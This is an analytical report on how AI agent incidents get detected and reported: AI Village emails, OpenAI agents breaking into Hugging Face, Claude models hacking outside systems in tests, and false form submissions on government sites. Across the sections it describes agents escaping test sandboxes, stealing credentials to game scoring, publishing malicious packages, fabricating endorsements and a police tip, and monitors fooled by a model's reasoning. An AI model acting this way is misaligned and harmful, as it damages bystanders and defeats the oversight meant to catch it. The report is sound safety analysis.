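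There is better evidence that fame helps a complaint spread. Slashdot's *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment* counted 6,900 likes and 1,800 reposts of Pike's message. A Hacker News snapshot on the site frontpage shows 1,295 comments on the message within about six hours. Hawking's Gizmodo story, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, put Pike's standing in the headline. The administrator of an after-school programme could have posted the same words and reached only a few dozen friends. Prominent people have since publicised other emails from agents, as Schneier (2026) did in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*.

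The effect of content is less obvious, because a lie can be harder for its recipient to notice than an unwelcome compliment. Anyone who found gratitude from a machine insulting could see what was wrong with the thank-you note just by reading it. One commenter in the frontpage snapshot called the autumn letters to charities the "real harm", but a charity worker could not have known the endorsement was false without asking Heifer whether it really used the tool. Few people do that for a pitch they intend to ignore. Heifer had the best reason to object, but the agents sent the false claims to other organisations, so the autumn emails were mostly what this report calls quiet harm.

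The pitches also resembled ordinary marketing. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp increase in promotional emails that an AI has evidently customised for each recipient. Sloan wrote it six months after the puzzle-game campaign, but games journalists were already receiving plenty of exaggerated pitches and had little reason to publicise one more. The effect of an email's content also depended on who read it. Pike already had strong views about AI companies and complained in a further post that they had trained their models on his work without credit or payment, so a compliment on that work was especially likely to anger him.

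The case for the date is weaker. The email opened with a reference to Christmas Day, which made it seem more intrusive and gave reporters an easy detail. Hawking's article describes Pike waking up to the message on Christmas Day. There is also less competing news at Christmas, and Eisensee and Strömberg's research on disasters suggests that this helps a story get covered. But many people are away from their email over the holidays, which should reduce complaints. An equally angry post by Pike in mid-November would probably have reached a large audience too.

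The two episodes cannot show how much each factor contributed, because all three changed together. In autumn the agents sent mostly false claims to mostly obscure recipients on ordinary working days. In December they sent praise, often to famous people, at Christmas. The factors were also related, since Sage chose the kindness goal because of the holidays and that goal led the agents to write thank-you notes. In addition, newer models had joined the Village by December, and at least one had learned to find real addresses instead of inventing them. Most importantly, only one complaint became news, and any of these explanations could account for a single event.

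Sage could learn more from the emails its agents have already sent. It can tell from its logs who received them, so it could ask a sample of recipients from each episode whether they saw the message, whether they realised that an agent had sent it, and whether they told anyone. Sage could then roughly estimate how likely people are to notice, attribute and report such messages, with separate estimates for famous and obscure recipients and for false claims and praise.

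## The intrusion that Hugging Face detected

Anyone who read an AI Village email could see which project had sent it. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, which was far more serious than the emails. The company did not learn whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped from the closed test environment, collected access keys that people had left exposed online, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain administrator access to several internal systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that the agents guessed it might store solutions to the test and came to steal them. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was a bystander.

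### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | One team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed |
| June 27 | | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
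| July 5 | | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server; security tests resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break in; the security team cuts them off on July 13 | Unaware of the intrusion |
| July 16 | Announces an intrusion by an autonomous agent of unknown origin | |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | A security alert leads staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
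| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced stolen credentials that OpenAI found | Connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Publicly names its models |

OpenAI had much better records of these agents than Hugging Face did, and had them from the start. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. A developer's logs do little to help detect misbehaviour if warnings don't reach the people who would understand them.

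The published accounts disagree about when the two companies first spoke. OpenAI's technical report gives July 17. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, gives a date on or around July 20, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. Wolf may not have known about a routine customer enquiry, or may not have counted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were.

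How OpenAI discovered its own involvement matters more. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. They did not say whether the announcement had prompted the search, and Reuters could not establish why staff began searching the logs on the weekend of July 18.

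The technical report supports part of each account. According to the report, an automatic alert on July 19 about OpenAI's own network started the investigation, and nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion into its own systems, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI therefore found the attacks on its own systems internally, but needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect them to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

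Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had replaced stolen credentials and did not know which model the attacker had used, which fits this sequence. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for an independent investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports July 13 as the date when the agents lost access to Hugging Face. But the agreed scope covered events only through that day and excluded OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of July 19 and 20 depends mainly on OpenAI's statements.

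If that account is right, the identification was partly luck. OpenAI states that the activity behind the July 19 alert played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, the alert would not have come when it did. Hugging Face might still have traced the server address to OpenAI, but it hadn't publicly done so by July 16.

### Noticing the intrusion, recognising an agent and finding its owner

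Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by July 13. In its disclosure, it credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and identify related ones. On July 27, it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), though, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody prioritized them enough or connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts late. The agents had broken in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

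Hugging Face detected the intrusion too late to stop the agents from taking data, but the detection still led to a public record. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi stresses that the attack succeeded. The agents reached five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym.

Hugging Face relied on different evidence to recognise that the intruder was an agent. It saw many thousands of actions spread across short-lived computing environments, and software that resembled a framework for automated security research. By July 16 it was confident enough to write that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know who was behind it. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could report that an agent was responsible but not whose it was.

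Hugging Face considered whether someone had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was using a freely downloadable model that had none. Neither possibility involved a developer losing control of its own test. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Without OpenAI's admission, incident databases would probably have recorded an AI-assisted crime, and the case would be missing from the evidence on agents that misbehave without anyone wanting them to. The case also would not have led Anthropic to review its own test runs or outside researchers to look for traces of other agents.

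OpenAI's admission on July 21 did not make clear which model was mainly responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards. A week later OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and in August it said this prototype had carried out most of the intrusion. A reader who saw only the July 21 statement might have counted the intrusion mainly against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

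Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened to its systems, but it could not see how many agents took part or why. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggested a different motive from the one Hugging Face had inferred. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, because many believed their task was impossible and hoped to trick the scoring program.

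The agents also recruited one another, so these figures don't directly measure propensity either. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Agents that never found the board were not recruited this way. The incident counts as one case if we count outside reports and roughly 700 if we count agents, but neither number measures how often an isolated agent would break into a company.

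### What the investigation required

Hugging Face needed detailed logs, and some came from outside its own systems. Its disclosure mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later timeline mentions about 17,600 recovered actions. More than a quarter of those actions date from July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into its production systems. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a sponsored article by a security firm, Hugging Face also used logs that the agents had left on an outside computer from which they launched the attack. If the agents had deleted those logs, the record would have been much less complete.

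The same firm's monitoring service had copied 510 files from two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents kept their tools and stolen data. The files covered less than nine hours of the attack. Anyone could have found these repositories at the time, but a stranger would have had little reason to connect their contents with a break-in. The firm published its analysis after Hugging Face had explained what happened.

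Staff then had to make sense of the logs, but the agents had disguised much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

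Few victims could have done this so quickly. thezvi has little sympathy over the refusals, since Hugging Face could have applied beforehand to the programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give security teams wider access. But a company has to know that such programmes exist, and an AI company is more likely to know than most. Under Hugging Face's disclosure, a commenter asked whether smaller organisations could analyse a similar attack without a lot of expensive hardware, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2. The equipment may be affordable, but a small organisation would still need someone who knew how to use it.

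Hugging Face also had good reasons to publish. It wanted its users to replace their access keys and check their accounts for suspicious activity. It also wanted to advise other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. That advice suits a company whose business is hosting open models, though this is no reason to doubt the disclosure. A payroll software company would have had less to gain from describing its attacker in public. It might have told only the customers it was legally required to tell, without mentioning the agent.

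### Other organisations the agents reached

The agents also used other organisations' systems during the attack. They took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs was running without a password, and launched much of the attack from there. Modal has said its own platform was not compromised. The agents also stored files in an account on a platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". In its July 28 update, OpenAI counts four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face intrusion, two of which the agents only read. It also mentions a few more accounts that agents accessed in other tests.

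These account holders apparently did not discover the agents themselves. OpenAI says it identified the affected third parties in its own investigation and notified the services involved. In its account of the Modal episode, it does not mention the customer raising an alarm. This evidence is only indirect. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the outside computer and the storage account, so the owners may have heard from them first. A customer could also have noticed something odd and told nobody.

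The same agents were responsible for both incidents in the same week, so the contrast with Hugging Face suggests that the victim's ability to detect intrusions matters. It does not show how much, because the acts were so different. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. Reading the contents of one account with a valid key leaves far fewer signs, and a skilled security team might miss it too.

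An earlier episode at Hugging Face suggests the same thing. On May 26, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run used exposed keys belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository and set up a small relay for web traffic on the company's platform. Hugging Face's July disclosure does not mention this, but OpenAI described it in its August report. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed. The activity may have looked to its monitoring systems like ordinary use by the keys' owners.

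A weaker target would still be less likely to detect, attribute and report the same act. It would probably have fewer logs and nobody on duty to read them, and it would be less likely to suspect an agent. In a BBC interview carried in KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*, Wolf said that most companies do not realise the "game has changed". Intrusions into well-defended technology firms are therefore more likely to become known than the same intrusions elsewhere, although we cannot tell from one case how much more likely. This does not mean that such firms suffer most of the intrusions. Their defences presumably keep some agents out, which would make the public record even less representative.

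Companies without good monitoring may still notice an intrusion when something stops working. OpenAI's responders found the compromised server on July 5 only after the agents had overloaded it. The agents were more careful at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A small company that lost data to an equally careful agent might have no outage to investigate, so it might never find the intrusion or report it.

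## Breaches that the affected organisations had not noticed

After the Hugging Face intrusion became public, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It described these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. No victim's complaint led to any of these disclosures.

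### Four incidents in seven test runs

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on such tests, built the environments. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither company knew this until the review.

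| Model | Runs | What it did to outsiders | How the activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
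| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

In the July incidents, Claude got in by simple means such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. The models often targeted outside organisations after failing at the assigned task. The research model lost access to its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this.

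As far as Anthropic's accounts show, no victim expelled an agent, with one possible exception. In the Opus 4.7 case, the server became unresponsive, and someone at the affected company may have cut the connection, or the server may have failed. While inside that system, the agent found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Those instances could have been other runs of the same test or agents from somewhere else.

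Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them what they saw. Irregular said little more than that its own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Outsiders can at least check the Mythos 5 case, because Anthropic has published the transcript.

### The malicious package

A document inside Mythos 5's exercise mentioned a Python package that the fictional company's staff would install. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Claude decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had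 not blocked.

The package ran on 15 outside systems. In September, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials, and Claude used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour.

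The removal prevented further installations but could not undo the theft of the credentials. PyPI could act once it recognised that the code was dangerous, without knowing who had written it, and nothing in Anthropic's accounts suggests that anyone at PyPI suspected an agent before Anthropic told them. A bystander can therefore stop a harm without anyone learning that an agent caused it. Someone may be almost certain to notice such an act, but if they are very unlikely to attribute it to an agent, the expected number of reports is still close to zero.

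Better defences could make the public record less complete. A package that spread for a week and damaged thousands of computers would probably prompt an investigation into its origin, but people have much less reason to investigate one that disappears within an hour.

### What the two reviews covered

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its July review and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It searched the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained the fourth incident, which happened in January. The earliest of the first three happened in April. Anthropic does not say whether the fourth organisation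 had noticed anything.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It already knew about all four incidents when it began this scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as how the company found them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* correctly traces the January case to the test sessions missed in the first review.

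According to Anthropic, the 481 million included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and reward, and logs of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. The list ends with "and more", so it is incomplete. But it does not mention customers' use of Claude, and everything it names sounds like Anthropic's own testing, training or internal work, so the scan should not be read as a search of ordinary use.

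The scan's first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the remaining 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak check on the scan. A scan that catches only half of all such cases would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, and an unfamiliar kind of break-in might be harder to recognise.

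### The rate that the numbers give

Dividing the six runs disclosed in July by 141,006 gives about one run in 23,500. This rate applies to tests in which a model was told to attack something, had a possible route to the internet, and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so it is not a base rate for ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations as unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they favour persistence in getting around obstacles and companies run them many thousands of times. The company later tested the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, and found that they would have blocked all three July incidents. Such break-ins are therefore almost certainly rarer per task in ordinary use. The same can't be assumed of other harms, such as inventing an endorsement or misfiling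 a medical referral, because a capture-the-flag exercise gives an agent no occasion to commit them.

Even for these tests, the figure is very uncertain. Four of the six runs repeated one exercise and attacked the same company, so they are not independent. Counting incidents instead of runs gives one in 47,000. With only three incidents, a standard 95% confidence interval is about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

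The denominator also includes runs in which Claude could have reached the internet but didn't discover the connection or had no reason to use it. The rate for a single exercise could be much higher. If Anthropic had run the Opus 4.7 exercise a hypothetical 40 times, the rate for that exercise would be one in ten. The January incident can't be added to the overall rate because it came from outside the 141,006 runs, and Anthropic does not give the size of the missed set. It would be worse to divide all seven runs by 481 million, which gives one in 69 million, because many of those transcripts probably came from agents that could not have reached an outsider.

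A simulation of the Mythos 5 case shows how much harmful behaviour depends on opportunity. Anthropic gave several models an exercise they could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, with another AI system simulating the surrounding internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 4.7 did so in 22% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

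These percentages are closer to a measure of propensity than one in 23,500 is, but they are not rates for ordinary use either. The system running the simulation tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only when they had concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic also does not know how often similar conditions arise in real deployments, so nobody can convert the 82% into a base rate.

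Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Siren, a later test with a clearer denominator, in which Anthropic gave six models routine maintenance tasks in closed environments with deliberate flaws. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the four newest models misused credentials or files from outside the environment in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. However, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, the newest models raised the possibility that they were being tested. The researchers could not tell whether these models misbehaved less because they suspected a test or because they were better trained.

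### How often victims notice

Log reviews find victims whether or not they noticed anything, so they could in principle show how often victims notice a break-in, but two victims are far too few to estimate this. If half of all organisations detected such intrusions, two chosen at random would both miss theirs 25% of the time. If 70% did, both would still miss theirs 9% of the time. Later in its July post, Anthropic writes more broadly that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but it had heard from only two of the three.

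The victims were not a random sample either, because Claude got in through basic weaknesses. A company that protects a database with a weak password probably doesn't monitor it closely. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed its intruders and had a security team and automated monitoring. One of the three organisations Claude got into was a security company, but Anthropic does not say whether it was among the two that had answered.

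The two answers show that serious harm can go unnoticed, not just small errors in documents or emails that nobody reads. This holds whichever two organisations replied, because in each of the July incidents an agent gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's production systems.

### What a log review can miss

A log review can only find incidents in the records it covers. The July search missed the January incident because it did not include the relevant transcripts. Before that search, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, and it concedes that its monitoring had especially missed third-party evaluations.

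Settings can also remove the signals that reviewers rely on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic, so anyone looking for those requests later would have had to search the raw transcripts. The case involved people chatting with a model, but a similar setting could hide an agent's actions.

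Other organisations hold some of the relevant records. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's count of four does not include this incident.

The scan's first stage would also discard any case in which an agent harmed an outsider through a tool that left no web address in the transcript. The conclusion about "similar or worse severity" does not rule out less severe acts. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several, including one from July 18 that the company found only on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

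The reviewer's reliability also matters, and in the second stage the reviewer was Claude itself. Anthropic separately tested one of its regular monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the three July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the case. Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated it as one. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

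In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor did catch the model, but probably only because the model had identified the harm in writing. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. A similar run could easily have continued without such an obvious clue for the monitor.

People can make the monitor's mistake too. In July Anthropic took Claude's stated beliefs largely at face value and judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it regretted making such strong claims. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents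 partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, which makes the first three incidents stronger evidence of the models' propensity to cause harm than they had seemed in July.

An outside review could test these judgements. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its November 5 report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, but did not give the number of runs when it reported this. For now, Anthropic is the only source for the finding that the 481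 million transcripts contain no fifth serious case.

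## A false police tip and other acts on government websites

Anthropic searched for more break-ins and found no fifth serious case. It then looked for milder behaviour and found models acting on real websites in ways Anthropic had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic described a selection of these cases on October 9, 2026. The harm was slight each time, and in the best documented case the victim did not know that anything had happened.

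### The invented witness

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was taking part in an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted the tip form. It wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page had not described a suspect. The model asked the police to contact it but left the contact fields blank.

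The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions, which banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* places the tip in a test where Haiku was told to stop before the final submission, which makes the model look more disobedient. Search Engine Journal describes that test as a separate evaluation, in which Haiku sent several forms by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

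Nobody at the police department read the tip. According to UA.News, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, the form generated an email that went to a spam folder. Police have not explained why. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then and only afterwards found it in the site's records.

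The department called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, partly because of the order in which the company searched. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that after the cybersecurity tests it moved on to other situations in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allowed internet access. Even there it looked for severe incidents first, so a false entry in a web form came near the end of the search.

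The police knew about the tip only because Anthropic had told them, so the case counts as a miss in estimating how often bystanders notice agents. Someone who sorted incidents by who went public first would record it as a victim's report, because the police published a statement shortly before Anthropic's report came out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* relied on that statement, since Anthropic had not yet commented.

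### The other acts

| What the agent did | Body affected | Had it noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a false tip about a homicide | Philadelphia police | No |
| Filed 20 incomplete visa applications | US State Department | No sign that it had |
| Ran commands on a server through a software flaw | A university | Unknown |
| Queried map data directly with access tokens | A local government | Unknown |
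| Took data from a dashboard without paying the fee | A state agency | Unknown |
| Accessed a Medicare statistics portal | Australian government | Unknown |

The State Department confirmed the visa applications after Anthropic contacted it on October 8, and said it had processed none of them. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of Washington Post reporting, adds that the forms were incomplete and that the department found no compromise of its systems. The unprocessed forms are weak evidence about what officials noticed, since officials may never have opened them, or may have seen that they were useless and left them alone.

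Anthropic's report probably covers the same episode without naming the agency. An unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form on the real website. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* notes that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

News reports disagree about the year of the applications. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2026. The Vietnamese summary, published in October 2026, mentions August and May without a year, which most naturally means 2026. If 2026 is right, a model filed the 19 applications after Anthropic had started its transcript review, and the department heard about them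 five to ten weeks later. If 2025 is right, the department heard about them more than 13 months later.

The remaining American cases involved more skill. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a script on the server that would return any requested file, and used a flaw in that script to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph had been taken, but could not click through a local government's property map as a person would. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how the model instead found access tokens, pieces of text that a server accepts as permission to use it, and sent requests straight to the map's server. In the third case, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work when the model found that a state agency's dashboard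 gives every visitor a token. It used one to query a database that normally charges a fee.

Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved. It has not named them, partly at the request of organisations that did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems, so it is not known whether anyone at the agencies had seen the queries.

OpenAI had a similar case in Australia. On June 18, an agent accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later, on September 10. Those dates don't show when OpenAI learned of the access, or whether Australian officials had noticed it themselves. Statistics portals are built to answer queries, so a few extra ones from an agent would be hard to notice unless they broke something.

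### How ordinary noise hides an agent

Public bodies have to accept messages from almost anyone, and much of what they receive is worthless. Police tip lines get guesses and pranks, visa sites collect abandoned or incorrect forms, and search engines and researchers' scripts constantly query public databases. A minor act by an agent looks like the rest of this traffic, so staff have no reason to investigate it.

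Spam filters keep police from wasting time on false leads, but they also make such acts harder to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tip site receives 2,000 junk messages a year, that one of them comes from an agent, and that an officer who read it would have a 10% chance of recognising its origin. If the officer reads every message, the chance of identifying the agent is 10%. If a filter removes all 2,000 and the officer checks a random 100 of them, the chance falls to 0.5%.

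PyPI's removal of the malicious package that Mythos 5 published had a similar effect, although the security systems there flagged the package as a threat, whereas a spam filter just files the message with other junk. A police department with a good filter would report no false tips from agents, just like a department that no agent had contacted. The acts that remain in the public record are those that got past somebody's defences, and they are probably a small and unusual share of the total.

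If the filter had been off, someone in Philadelphia would have been much more likely to notice the tip, but still unlikely to attribute it to an agent. People there normally review tips before passing them on to investigators. A reviewer would have seen a vague, anonymous message that asked for a reply but gave no address, and would most likely have blamed a careless member of the public.

An agent is also harder to spot when it spreads its activity over many sites. A thousand nearly identical tips would stand out if they all went to one department, but not if each went to a different organisation. Haiku was working on randomly selected pages, so its activity was spread out in much the same way. Nineteen visa applications in a month might have looked like a cluster, but only if someone had compared them.

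Although the filter had hidden the tip, the police still had it and could confirm Anthropic's account. Other bodies might not have been able to. Gmail, for example, deletes spam after 30 days, so an office that kept its tips only in a Gmail inbox would have had nothing left to check after 81 days. Outside researchers could not have found the tip because it left no public trace, unlike the probing of government sites that they have uncovered.

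### Whether harms this small should count against a model

There are good reasons to give these cases little weight. No investigator followed the false lead, and no official processed the visa forms. Anthropic considers all of the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The tip is particularly poor evidence that the model is prone to misbehave, because the instructions allowed form submissions and the test sent the model to real pages. A better-designed test would have prevented it with no change to the model. The tip should count for less in a tally than the theft of several hundred rows of company data.

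The main counterargument is that the recipients, not the model, kept the damage small. Haiku would have written the same words if the email had reached a detective. The Philadelphia police made a similar argument, saying that their safeguards limited the impact but did not make the fabrication less serious.

Anthropic also sees what it calls "persistence" in most of the cases, where a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company accepts that the same behaviour could do far more damage in stronger models. An expert interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint likewise warned that such problems could worsen as models improve, and suspected that AI companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed.

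The July break-ins support this view, since they also often followed a failure at the assigned task. Similarly, the research model that could not open its practice form turned to a real one, which is much less damaging than using a company's database. Propensity is therefore better judged by what a model did in the circumstances as it understood them than by how much harm followed. By that standard, the visa forms and the university server matter more than the false tip, although the tip received more attention.

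The published incidents do not give a base rate. According to the Vietnamese summary, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents it had found. The published examples also lack a count of the runs in which a model met the same kind of obstacle and stopped. Sydney Von Arx, who directs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, called the disclosures insufficient and urged the company to investigate the causes further. Anthropic has since moved some tests offline and cut live internet access for its internal evaluations. It has also built tools that blocked all of the known behaviours when it repeated the tests. This result is less reassuring about behaviours that no review has yet found.

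### Duties to tell victims and regulators

The Super Intelligence Force, a new US federal unit that oversees AI development and safety, announced a notification requirement on the day of Anthropic's report. Companies must tell affected parties about security incidents involving their models and deal with the consequences, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The force called the process "not optional", but PJ Media points out that it specified no penalties for companies that fail to notify affected parties.

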